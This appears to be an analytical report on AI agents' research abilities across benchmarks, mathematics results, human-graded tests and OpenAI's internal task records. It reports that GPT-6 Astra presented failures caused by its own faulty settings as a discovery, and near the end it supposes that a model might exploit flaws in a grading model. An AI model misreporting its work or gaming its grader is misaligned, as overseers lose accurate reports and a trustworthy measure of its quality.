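Most of the benefit came from a faster start. Kimi K3 reached its first valid solution 9.2 minutes sooner. At its usual final score, that would add about 22 points, roughly its whole gain. When Qin and colleagues removed differences in the timing and quality of first solutions, the gain became negative for every agent, so experience didn't help the agents improve a solution once they had one.

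Newer models showed little sign of using experience better. GPT-5.6 Sol gained more search efficiency than GPT-5.4 but improved less in its first and final solutions. When Qin and colleagues repeated the comparison for GPT-5.6 Sol, its gain in search efficiency varied by up to 7 points, more than either model's whole gain. The models differed more clearly without any experience, when GPT-5.6 Sol scored almost eight points more than GPT-5.4, which left it less room to improve.

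Qin and colleagues also tested notes alone on one series of forecasting tasks. Each agent started afresh with notes on lessons from its earlier tasks, notes from an unrelated series, or no notes. Relevant notes improved the first solution for three of four models compared with unrelated notes, but made their search less efficient. Final results didn't consistently improve. In one case, very specific notes led Sonnet 4.6 to stick with a weaker type of forecasting model.

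### Why the results disagree

| | EdgeBench | EBR-bench | Qin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Repeated scores or comments from a judge | Events in the game; agents must discover the objectives | Results on development data; test scores hidden |
| Memory | History, notes and the work itself | Notes and summaries; each game starts afresh | History, files and code; the next task is different |
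| Measure | Best score so far | Better of the last two playthroughs | Difference between agents with and without experience |

Differences between the models tested can't explain the July disagreement, because Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 took both tests. Differences in how the tests measure progress explain some of it. A best score so far can never fall, so it rises even when an agent isn't improving. If an agent's game scores varied randomly with a standard deviation of two objectives, the best of 30 playthroughs would be about four objectives above the agent's average. But EdgeBench's comparison with separate attempts shows that luck isn't the whole explanation.

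Memory probably matters more. An EdgeBench agent that improves a program keeps the better program, even if it has learned nothing it could use elsewhere. In EBR-bench, an agent has to turn its experience into advice and apply that advice in a new game. Agents that Qin and colleagues gave only notes had to do much the same, and their final results didn't reliably improve either. The effect of feedback is harder to judge because nobody has varied feedback alone. Epoch AI could test this by giving agents, after each playthrough, a list of the objectives they missed.

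These differences don't explain why models began to improve at the board game in the autumn. Epoch AI changed the prompt and banned a card during that period, but its learning score compares each model with itself, so the newest models probably learn better from practice. Qin and colleagues didn't test Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 or either of the Gemini 4 models, so it is unknown whether the improvement extends to a series of research tasks. Their tasks were also short enough for an agent without experience to catch up quickly, though longer tasks might not change that. When the researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol 60 minutes per task instead of 15 on one series, experience helped its first solutions more and its final solutions less.

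## Research in science, mathematics and the literature

Most of the research tasks considered so far come from machine learning, which AI companies know well and have strong reasons to train for. The non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) tests agents on more of the scientific process with AstaBench, a set of more than 2,400 problems. The problems fall into four categories: finding and understanding scientific literature, writing and running code, analysing data, and end-to-end discovery, in which an agent carries out a whole research workflow.

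### Scores and costs on AstaBench

When Ai2 published its first results in August 2025, the best agent was its own Asta v0, which passes tasks to specialised sub-agents and scored about 53%. Ai2's *AstaBench update* (2026) gives results for six newer models in a general-purpose harness. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 58.0%, Claude Opus 4.6 55.3%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 54.5%, GPT-5.5 52.9%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 49.6% and GPT-5.4 46.5%. The best score rose by only about five points in eight months, although the newer models did not use a harness built for science.

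Progress varied by category:

| Category | Rise in the top score since August 2025 | Leader among the newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Literature | Moderate | GPT-5.5, narrowly ahead of the best Claude model |
| Code and execution | Substantial | GPT-5.5 |
| Data analysis | Moderate | GPT-5.5 |
| End-to-end discovery | Substantial | Claude Opus 4.7 |

The moderate rise in literature work fits FutureSearch's web research tests, in which GPT-5.5 beat GPT-5 only at high effort.

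Opus 4.7 scored 2.7 points higher overall than Opus 4.6, mostly because it gained 10.2 points in end-to-end discovery. If the four categories have equal weight, that gain accounts for about 2.6 of the 2.7 points. Opus 4.7 scored slightly lower than Opus 4.6 on code and execution.

Opus 4.7 cost $3.54 per problem, 62% more than Opus 4.6. In end-to-end discovery it took 54% more steps and cost 65% more, so most of the extra cost came from taking more steps, and some of its gain in score may have too. GPT-5.5 cost $1.61 per problem, less than half as much as Opus 4.7, and scored 6.4 points more than GPT-5.4. It did relatively badly at end-to-end discovery, though it led in the other categories.

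A Claude model scores the end-to-end work, which may favour Claude agents over GPT-5.5. This matters less when both agents are Claude models.

### Good parts and failed projects

The hardest end-to-end tasks in AstaBench ask an agent to turn a research idea into working code and a written report. In August 2025, Ai2's best agent often got 60% to 70% of the required steps right but completed only 3% of the tasks perfectly. Ai2's April update gives no completion rate for the newer models.

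Both figures can be true because one failed stage can undermine a whole project. Suppose an agent attempts ten projects with five stages each: finding data, cleaning it, choosing a method, running the analysis and drawing a conclusion. It gets 40 of the 50 stages right, or 80%. If each project contains one of the ten errors, none of the conclusions can be trusted, but if all ten errors fall in the same two projects, the other eight are sound. If the errors were spread at random, about three projects would be sound. Ai2's figures look like the result of random errors, since an agent that gets 65% of steps right would then complete about 3% of eight-step projects.

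A score for separate skills therefore says little about how many projects an agent will finish.

### Judgement calls in genomics

OpenAI's *GeneBench-Pro* (Li and Ho, 2026) is a benchmark designed so that the stages depend on each other. It has 129 problems in genomics and related areas of medicine, each of which would take an expert roughly 10 to 40 hours. The agent gets flawed data files, a short description of the experiment and a quantity to estimate, but no instructions on how to estimate it. Each problem has 3 to 13 decision points (median 6), where a plausible wrong choice leads to a different answer.

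One problem concerns screening for a recessive disease, which a child can inherit only if both parents carry a faulty copy of a gene. A person of African ancestry has tested negative. The agent has to estimate the risk to a child of this person and a partner drawn from a list:

risk to the child = chance the person is a carrier despite the test × chance the partner is a carrier × 1/4

The correct values are 0.0396 for the first chance and about 0.28 for the second, which gives a risk of 0.00277.

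The two chances are hard to estimate, though multiplying them is simple. The agent has to tell a real deletion in the gene from a similar stretch of DNA that looks like one in the test. It has to recognise when several markers belong to the same copy of the gene and count them once. It also has to estimate how often the test misses each kind of fault in people of each ancestry, and average the partner's risk over the whole list even though only some partners have test results.

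If an agent gets everything right except the last decision and puts the partner's chance at 0.20, its answer will be 0.00198. That is almost 30% too low, but nothing in the output will look wrong. OpenAI marks such an attempt as a failure because anyone who used the answer would be relying on a wrong number.

Li and Ho simulated all the data. With real data, two competent analysts can make different defensible choices and reach different answers, so a long problem can seem hard merely because the benchmark accepts only one of those answers. Simulation let Li and Ho make sure that the files support a single answer and that plausible mistakes produce clearly different ones. However, the problems are less realistic because they don't have the gaps in documentation and oddities found in real studies.

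OpenAI ran each of these models ten times per problem. The table shows results at each model's best effort setting.

| Model | Average pass rate | Problems never solved | Problems solved at least half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4.9% | 77.5% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.9% | 67.4% | 4.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.0% | 64.3% | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 28.7% | 45.7% | 30.2% |

The best model from another company, Claude Opus 4.8, passed 16.0% of the time.

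The pass rate rose almost sixfold from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 Sol, but the underlying improvement may be smaller. If passing each problem took six independent correct decisions, GPT-5.2 would have made each one correctly about 60% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol about 81%. This conversion is rough because the problems vary so much in difficulty.

Reasoning clearly contributed. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 3.7% of the time with reasoning switched off, 14.4% at low effort and 28.7% at maximum effort. The same model was tested each time, so differences in size or training data can't explain the increase.

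The gap between generations is harder to interpret. Li and Ho tested draft problems on frontier models, and one of their design rules, that agents should fail at several different decision points, favours problems those models couldn't solve. If the trial models were GPT-5.5 or older, some of GPT-5.6 Sol's lead comes from the way OpenAI built the test. Outside experts reviewed only 82 of the 129 problems. In one, they found that the official answer came from the wrong statistical method, and Li and Ho corrected it. Any similar errors in the other 47 would lower every model's score.

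Li and Ho read selected explanations by GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to see what had improved. Both models usually noticed the warning signs in the data, but GPT-5.6 Sol more often changed its analysis because of them. In one problem, the agent had to estimate how a gene affects the amount of a protein, using measurements of six fragments of that protein. Two of the fragments gave misleading readings in people with certain versions of the gene. GPT-5.5 removed some bad calibration runs and then averaged all six fragments, while GPT-5.6 Sol checked each fragment separately and left out the two that disagreed with the rest. These cases were hand-picked, so they don't show how common the difference is.

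### Mistakes a research intern would avoid

Agents sometimes miss the warning sign altogether. For *Act As a Real Researcher*, Wang, Lv and colleagues (2026) asked researchers, from undergraduate interns to senior PhD students, to write tasks from their own experience that people find easy and agents tend to get wrong. The resulting benchmark, AARRI-Bench, has 82 tasks from AI research, but many test habits needed in any science, such as checking data and remembering a colleague's objections.

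Claude Opus 4.7 completed 68.3% of the tasks in a minimal harness called Mini-SWE-Agent, the best result among 16 combinations of model and harness. The same model completed 62.2% in Claude Code, a more elaborate harness. Wang and colleagues suggest that complex harnesses hinder strong models, but the difference is only five tasks.

In one task, the agent had to review a manuscript with fabricated data. The final decimal digits of all the results were identical, which a human reader would quickly find suspicious. Only Opus 4.7 in Claude Code noticed this. The other agents, including the same model in another harness, Hermes Agent, criticised smaller flaws instead. In a different task, the agent had to propose research directions without repeating any that had already been rejected. Opus 4.7 in Hermes Agent proposed the same rejected idea twice in different words, even though it had noted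 the risk in its reasoning.

The contributors deliberately chose tasks that are hard for agents, and almost all the runs took less than ten minutes, so the 68.3% doesn't estimate how much of an intern's job an agent can do. The errors are more informative than the score, because an agent that missed fabricated data would undermine everything it later built on them, however good the rest of its work was.

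### Open problems in mathematics

Reasoning gains have carried over to real research most clearly in mathematics. In mid-2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with internal Claude models. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months, more than between 1992 and 2025. The earlier record for a whole year was four.

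Such a count is better evidence than a company's list of successes, because the ranking depends on how much mathematicians discuss a problem, not on whether a model solved it. But the count doesn't show how much of each solution came from AI, as people and models often work together. Epoch AI counts a problem on its own list as solved by AI only if the core ideas clearly came from AI. It didn't give one solution that label after an author said it would be practically impossible to draw a sharp line between the human and AI contributions.

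The unit distance problem is a clearer case, and Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* gives it as an example of a significant autonomous contribution. The problem asks how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a large square grid with one-unit spacing, almost every point has four others at distance one, which makes about 2n pairs. If the spacing is one fifth of a unit, almost every point has 12, because moving three steps along one axis and four along the other also covers a distance of one unit (3² + 4² = 5²). The total is then about 6n. Well-chosen finer grids do better. In 1946, Paul Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better than such grids. An internal OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026).

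In August, Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) still described answers to Erdős's problems as AI's greatest mathematical successes. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which comes from a different area, the study of waves. A wave can concentrate sharply for an instant, as when a circular ripple contracts to a point, but it soon spreads out again. The conjecture, from 1991, states how much smoother a wave must be on average over a period of time than at its worst instant.

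The proof also settles two other central conjectures in every dimension. One of them, the Kakeya conjecture, concerns how small a region can be if it has room for a needle pointing in every direction. Mathematicians had settled its three-dimensional case only in 2025. According to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), the models found the proof on 18 October, and a computer-checkable version was ready the next day.

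The unit distance result is a counterexample and the local smoothing result is a general proof. djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results on the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade, even though a machine's ability to search through many candidates might make counterexamples easier for it to find.

OpenAI also released results on 372 open problems on 6 October. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems to the model, so the model got results on about 9% of them. It fully solved 63% of the 372, and 21% of the results were counterexamples. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that the computation cost $100 to $1,000 per result. If the failed attempts cost as much as the successful ones, the total was about $1,100 to $11,000 per result, which is still cheap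 compared with months of a mathematician's time.

These successes came on problems similar to those reasoning models are trained on. Going from competition questions to open problems does count as transfer, but it is a much smaller step than going from mathematics to genomics.

### What formal proof checking adds

A referee can take months to check a long proof and still miss a gap. A formal proof avoids this problem because it is written in a language such as Lean, in which every step must follow from the axioms or from results already proved, and a small program checks each step. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) notes that the formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis runs to 17 million lines. Nobody could read all of them, but the program's check makes that unnecessary.

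OpenAI provided a complete Lean proof for 42% of its October results. Within four days, it had withdrawn three results and repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues consider corrections like these normal for advanced mathematics. Such mistakes matter more when a model produces hundreds of manuscripts at once, because referees can't keep up.

Formal checking still requires people to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. In Lean, for example, subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, so a careless translation can make a deep question trivial. But reading a statement of a few lines, along with its definitions, is far easier than reading the proof.

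Models can formalise their own proofs. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's account of ten results from an early version of Astra. The model found the solutions using tokens that would have cost customers about $2,000, then formalised its arguments.

### Whether a solved problem is the right measure

Many mathematicians accept that the results are correct but doubt that they measure progress. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) contains a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. The medalists grant that models can now solve major problems in many fields, but object that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding.

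In the past, anyone who solved a famous problem had to develop new ideas, which other mathematicians then discussed, simplified and eventually put into textbooks. A solution was therefore a reliable sign of new insight. It is no longer one if a company can produce solutions without this process, and the medallists fear that large numbers of true-or-false answers could destroy the conditions in which new ideas develop. They also object that rushed announcements leave no time to credit earlier work.

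In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) call OpenAI's October release "industrial pollution". They argue that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading, criticising and generalising its proof, and that human attention limits how much of this they can do. In their view, machine-checked proofs that nobody absorbs add little to shared knowledge, and releasing 722 manuscripts at once makes the useful ones harder to find.

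Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replies in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) that mathematicians have long relied on results they don't fully understand. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, for instance, is spread over thousands of pages, more than any one person can absorb. Nguyen argues that mathematicians could build on machine-made theorems in the same way, and that a group of them could work out the ideas behind a proof after a model had found it.

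The reply is partly convincing, because a true theorem is useful even to someone who can't follow its proof. But it doesn't show that anyone will interpret the proofs when hundreds arrive together. Some evidence suggests that they contain ideas worth extracting. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer calls two of the October solutions "deeply creative". Both used a technique from his own work, though he thought the two problems could hardly be further apart. The technique was known, as in most of the agents' machine learning solutions, but Sauer was stunned to see where the model had used it. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) expects that mathematicians who understood the ideas in all 372 papers could do many new things with them, some of practical value.

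The dispute limits what the count of solved problems can show about whether reasoning gains carry over to research. The count is very strong evidence that models can answer hard questions, but people had already chosen and stated those questions, and had discussed some for decades.

### Cheap checking in mathematics and in the laboratory

In both a proof and a genomics analysis, one false step ruins the result. But Lean reports which step of a proof fails, so a model can repair it and try again as often as its budget allows. An agent working on a GeneBench-Pro problem gets no such report, and its wrong answers are hard to distinguish from right ones.

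A low success rate is also tolerable when proofs can be checked with certainty. If an agent produces 1,000 candidate proofs and 90 are right, a rate close to OpenAI's in October, a proof checker keeps those 90 and rejects the rest.

Suppose the agent proposes 1,000 hypotheses in biology, of which 90 are true, and a laboratory tests each of them with an experiment that confirms 80% of true hypotheses and 5% of false ones. It will confirm 72 true hypotheses and about 46 false ones, so almost four in ten of the confirmed findings will be wrong. Repeating the 118 positive experiments would leave about 58 true findings and two false ones, but the two rounds together would miss more than a third of the 90 true hypotheses.

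The cost and duration of experiments widen the gap. If each experiment costs $2,000 and takes two weeks, a first round of 1,000 costs $2 million, and the agent waits two weeks for its first results even if the laboratory can run them all at once. A model that reasons better can reduce the cost by proposing fewer false hypotheses, but it can't shorten the time the cells take to grow.

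## Work graded by people

Models tend to do worse at work that people have to judge than at tasks with automatic scoring. A proof checker can reject a false step, but no program can reliably decide whether an experiment is worth running or a chart is clear enough to publish. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had tested could solve. On a more open-ended research task, the same model chose poor measures of success and misjudged which information mattered.

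### Designing evaluations and rating arguments

Kinniment and colleagues included judgement tasks in METR's November 2026 update. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. Designing evaluations is hard even for professionals, whose benchmarks often saturate early or turn out to have loopholes. A weak design can look fine until someone runs it on several models, so developers can't easily reward good designs in training.

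Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but that METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this work, compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. The likely explanation for this apparent conflict is that a design can meet a minimum standard without being good enough for METR to use.

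Suppose the researchers score designs out of 10. The bar is 5, and a design is useful if it scores at least 8. Designs from last year's models average 2, and designs from this year's average 5.2, with a standard deviation of 1. The average is now just above the bar, but only about one design in 400 would be useful. Another gain of the same size would make about two thirds of them useful. This invented example shows how a large improvement can leave the count of useful designs at zero.

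A count of zero is also weaker evidence when fewer designs are scored. If the researchers had scored 10 designs and found none useful, the true rate of useful designs could still be as high as 26%. With 50 designs, the upper limit would be 6%.

In another METR task, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The arguments probably come from Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, a dataset of rated arguments that METR also used to test Opus 5.5 before its release. Researchers often need this skill to decide whether an objection is sound before spending money on an experiment to answer it.

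Disagreement among people isn't enough to explain why a model would predict a person's ratings of arguments less well than another person does. Suppose half the variation in people's ratings reflects the quality of the argument and half reflects personal taste. Two people's ratings would correlate at 0.5, while ratings based only on quality would correlate at about 0.71 with either person's. A model could therefore predict a person's ratings better than another person does. If it predicts them worse, it is either missing some of the quality or lacks tastes that the human raters share, and only the first is a weakness in reasoning.

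Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientist whose Holistic Agent Leaderboard compared agents at different effort settings, welcomed METR's move towards more creative evaluations. Kapoor was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks, and said that a fuller understanding would take much more work.

### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

Epoch AI grades models on work that its employees do regularly. The tests began in February, when Anson Ho, who led the paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, tried to get agents to do Ho's job. The agents failed every task, though Ho expected that to change by the end of the decade. *How close is AI to taking my job* argues that researchers should do more of this subjective grading on realistic tasks, because the same bottlenecks keep limiting benchmarks.

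Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the larger October round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Epoch AI graded the results with a rubric listing the requirements it would apply to an employee's work. A score of 100% would mean Epoch AI could safely automate the task.

In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with an average of 65%. Epoch AI would have rejected every submission or sent it back for revision. The models may have met the easier requirements, so a score of 65% doesn't mean they are 65% of the way to doing the job. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run.

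The most revealing fault came in a small trial study that GPT-6 Astra ran on other models. It gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer, and it then presented these failures as an important discovery about the models' abilities. A model that answers 80% of questions correctly with enough tokens would score about 62% if it lost 22% of its runs this way. An experienced researcher would be suspicious of so many empty answers and check the settings first.

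Models were better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at picking up patterns from examples. Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style but still produced a chart cluttered with information, while a human designer made a simple one. On a more basic charting task, it usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, so Epoch AI dropped that task from the test and now partly automates this step in its daily work.

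Hong published the next round on 17 November, with Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models. None met the standard for an employee, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the two highest ECI scores. The verdict is too coarse to show that benchmark gains don't carry over to real work.

GPT-6.2 Astra scored eight ECI points higher than GPT-6 Astra. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.15, that gain would raise a score of 65% to about 86%. If the rubric behaved like such a benchmark, GPT-6.2 Astra would have scored below 100% even if the general improvement had carried over in full.

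It might not have completed any task perfectly either. Suppose each task has 20 requirements and a model meets each one independently. At 65% per requirement, it would complete a task perfectly about once in 5,500 attempts. At 86%, it would do so about 5% of the time, but would still have a 58% chance of failing all 11 tasks. Rubric scores therefore give much more information about differences between generations than the number of acceptable submissions.

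### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index also relies on human judgement, but scores on it have risen quickly. It gives agents real freelance projects and counts how often people judge the agent's work at least as good as the professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) reported that the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's announcement of Fable 5.2 reported 41.3% for that model at high effort and about 21% for both Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

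A reader's comment under Hong and colleagues' article says the index covers 240 projects in 23 fields. With that many projects, a rise from 2.5% to 41.3% means going from 6 successes to 99. Fable 5.2 leads Opus 5.5 by about 20 points, with a margin of error of about 8, so the lead is unlikely to be due to chance. The odds of success have grown about 27-fold since October 2025. Measured in log-odds, about a third of that growth came between Fable 5.1, which scored 17.9%, and Fable 5.2.

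Some of the improvement may come from fixing basic problems. According to the same comment, 45.6% of the early failures were work below professional standard and 35.7% were incomplete or malformed files. A developer can train a model to finish a job and produce files that open, because a program can check both. But these fixes probably don't explain the whole rise, because even if every incomplete or malformed submission had become acceptable, the best agent's success rate would have reached only about 37%.

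The index and Epoch AI's test seem to give different rates of acceptable work by models. For Fable 5.1, the difference could easily be due to chance. If its chance of success on each of Epoch AI's 11 tasks were 17.9%, the same as on a freelance project, it would fail all of them about 11% of the time.

Chance is a much less plausible explanation for Fable 5.2's results. With a 41.3% chance of success on each task, it would fail 11 in a row about once in 350 attempts. Dropping the chart task made Epoch AI's test harder, but counting that task as a success would raise the chance of such a poor result only to about 2%. So if the November round was about as long as October's and again produced no acceptable work, Epoch AI's standard is harder to meet than the index's.

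Epoch AI's tasks are probably harder than the freelance projects. A freelance project normally comes with a brief and the files the worker needs, while Epoch AI's tasks require a model to gather context for itself. Epoch AI also requires a model to meet every requirement, whereas an agent passes a freelance project by matching what one professional delivered, even if that work had flaws. Little of the freelance work is research, so Epoch AI's test is the better guide to research even though it is much smaller.

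### Training on what programs can check

One explanation for weak results on work graded by people is that reinforcement learning depends on automatic checks, which are rarely possible for research plans. This fits Epoch AI's finding that faster progress was concentrated in programming and mathematics. Models have also improved rapidly at games with clear outcomes. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning more than 90% of games at the basic difficulty.

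The explanation does not easily account for the Remote Labor Index, where people judge success and scores have still risen quickly, or for agents' weak results on a research task that is easy to score. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes that task, InnovationEval, which tests whether agents can match a training technique from a recent paper they have never seen. The technique trains a model to learn from its own earlier mistakes. Agents could choose any method, and Epoch AI measured how much it improved performance. The best attempt achieved 15% of the paper's gain, despite using thousands of dollars of computing time on experiments.

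A program could score the result, so a lack of automatic checking can't have directly caused that failure. Inventing a technique may be hard for other reasons. But this is only one paper, and its technique may have been unusually hard to match. Ease of checking could still matter indirectly if developers have trained models on many short problems with known answers and few projects that lead to a new method.

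In TasteVal's four-task comparison, Opus 5 kept its lead over Opus 4.5 when neither model could see a score. The available evidence is therefore slightly against the related prediction that newer models lose much of their advantage without one.

### Strict and unstated human standards

People may also expect more than automatic tests measure. A colleague cares whether code is readable and solves the right problem, as well as whether it passes its tests. Agents' scores dropped when METR judged their software as a whole, which supports this explanation. A lack of training can't easily explain the drop, because developers can train agents on automatic scores for software.

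People don't write down everything they want. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) gives an example from an early trial of the model. Mollick asked it to recreate, in a fun way, a notoriously demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The model researched the 35 major works on the reading list, built a website and had other agents check the claims against the sources. Mollick found no major errors and thought the work would have taken people months.

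The first version, however, was an accurate but joyless fifteen-week course with tests. When Mollick asked for something beautiful, the model made a childish game about ringing bells. The model also wrote confident explanations of why a poem's rhythm or wording mattered without considering what Auden had said about them. It fixed each problem within minutes once it was pointed out, but identified none of them itself.

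Mollick wasn't sure whether to blame the model's taste, its abilities or the instructions. The request for fun was explicit, so the joyless first version looks like the model's fault. The cause is less clear for the bell game, since "beautiful" could mean many things. A new employee would have the same difficulty but would learn colleagues' preferences over months. Models may learn them too with enough feedback, though Fable 5.1's cluttered chart shows that a set of examples isn't always sufficient.

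It would help to know how employees score on Epoch AI's rubric. Their first drafts often need revision too, so if a typical draft met 85% of the requirements, a model at 65% would trail it by 20 percentage points rather than 35. Comparing a model's first attempt with a person's finished work measures the effect of revision as well as skill.

### Small samples and inconsistent grading

Progress could also be real but hard to detect. Human grading is slow, so tests that rely on it tend to have few tasks. Suppose graders compare two generations on 11 tasks and decide which did better on each. If the models were equally good, the newer one would win at least nine about 3% of the time and at least eight about 11% of the time, so only nine or more wins would be convincing evidence of improvement. A newer model that is really better on 70% of such tasks would win nine or more only 31% of the time,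 so the test would usually miss a fairly large improvement.

Graders' standards can also change. Someone who sees better AI work every month may start to mark down faults that seemed minor a year earlier. Removing tasks that models have learned to do has a similar effect, because each new average covers only the harder work that remains. Matt Putz of METR, who co-wrote the update, expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

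Random error doesn't explain the failures, though. It would make some bad work look good as well as some good work look bad, and Epoch AI found nothing acceptable from any of the six models in October. Strict standards explain that result better, since meeting 65% of a rubric is far from meeting all of it. But strictness alone doesn't explain why models did worst on the open-ended requirements, because employees have to meet both those and the well-defined ones. The kind of training models receive probably explains part of that difference.

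### What to expect from the next generation

Each explanation predicts a different pattern of results:

| Main cause | Average rubric score | Share of work people accept |
|---|---|---|
| Training on checkable tasks | Rises more slowly than automatic scores, especially on open-ended requirements | Stays low for open-ended work |
| Strict human standards | Rises about as fast as automatic scores | Stays near zero, then rises quickly |
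| Small samples and inconsistent grading | Rises or falls unpredictably in small tests | Rises steadily in large tests |

The rise in the Remote Labor Index fits the prediction for strict standards, because acceptance started near zero and grew quickly. It also fits the prediction for small samples, because the index is the largest of the three human-graded tests and shows the clearest trend. The rise is harder to reconcile with the view that models improve only where a program can check their work, unless freelance projects are easier to check than they seem.

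Developers could also change the pattern by making judged work easier to score. If a second model can apply a rubric nearly as well as an expert, reinforcement learning can use its scores, and open-ended work could improve as quickly as code has. However, the trained model might learn to exploit flaws in the grading model, and its scores would then rise much faster than people's opinion of its work. METR's result on philosophical arguments suggests that models can't yet grade reasoning reliably.

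Epoch AI is well placed to distinguish between the explanations. When Anthropic releases the next Fable, Epoch AI's staff could grade its submissions together with Fable 5.1's from October, in random order and without knowing which model produced each one. They would need to keep the tasks that models can already do and report scores for the well-defined and open-ended requirements separately. If both sets of scores rose equally, strict standards would be the better explanation. If only the scores for well-defined requirements rose, training would be the better explanation.

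## Records of tasks delegated inside AI companies

AI companies can observe far more real work than Epoch AI's staff could grade, because their researchers give agents tasks all day. OpenAI published records of these tasks twice in 2026, in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* on 6 September and *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* on 18 November. Of the October tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents completed 46% without anyone stepping in, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

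### How OpenAI counts a success

The tasks are requests that OpenAI's researchers made during their work, not problems designed as a test. OpenAI counted everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure. It grouped the tasks by an estimate of how long each would have taken a person. For the September report, an AI agent judged whether each task had succeeded.

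OpenAI left out tasks with unclear outcomes when calculating the success rate. If 40 of 100 tasks clearly succeed, 40 clearly fail and 20 are unclear, this method gives a success rate of 50%, but the true rate could be between 40% and 60%. The unclear cases probably include much of the open-ended work, where success is hardest to recognise.

The September and November success rates can't be combined into one trend. In the September data, a task could count as a success even if a human had helped, and over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had involved at least one intervention. The November rates count only tasks completed without intervention, and OpenAI had also updated its method, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) notes.

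### Success rates in March and October

The November report applied the updated method to both months:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 | Gain in points | Growth in odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | 23 | 2.9-fold |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | 22 | 3.6-fold |

The gains span about three generation changes, from GPT-5.4 to GPT-6 Astra. The rates are given by month, not by model, so they don't show how much each release contributed.

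Fitting a logistic curve like METR's to each month's two rates gives a rough time horizon. If tasks in the two ranges take about 2.8 and 5.7 hours respectively, the midpoints on a logarithmic scale, the 50% horizon was 51 minutes in March and 2 hours 13 minutes in October. At that rate, the horizon doubled about every five months, slightly slower than METR's 131 days for models released since 2023.

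The 80% horizon rises much less, from about 13 minutes to 16. The odds of success grew more on the longer tasks, which flattened the curve of success rate against task length, and a flatter curve must be followed to shorter tasks before it reaches 80%. Both 80% figures are extrapolated to tasks far shorter than those in the table, so the small increase is weak evidence that agents hardly improved at short tasks.

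In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. On October's curve, an agent would complete a 24-hour task (three working days) without help about 17% of the time. Few people would call that reliable, but it is compatible with OpenAI's description, which allows for human direction and specifies no success rate.

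### How the mix of tasks changes the success rate

At list prices, the median researcher's daily use of agents was worth just over $600 in mid-August and $2,400 in October. Part of the increase may come from more expensive models and changes to harnesses, but with growth this fast, researchers were probably also delegating work they had previously done themselves.

If the new work is harder, the overall success rate can stay flat while agents improve at everything. Suppose researchers delegate 100 tasks to an old model and later delegate 100 to its successor:

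| | Easy tasks completed | Hard tasks completed | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 48 of 80 (60%) | 2 of 20 (10%) | 50% |
| New model | 40 of 50 (80%) | 10 of 50 (20%) | 50% |

The new model does better on both hard and easier tasks, but half of its tasks are hard, compared with a fifth of the old model's. It would have completed 68% of its tasks if only a fifth of them had been hard.

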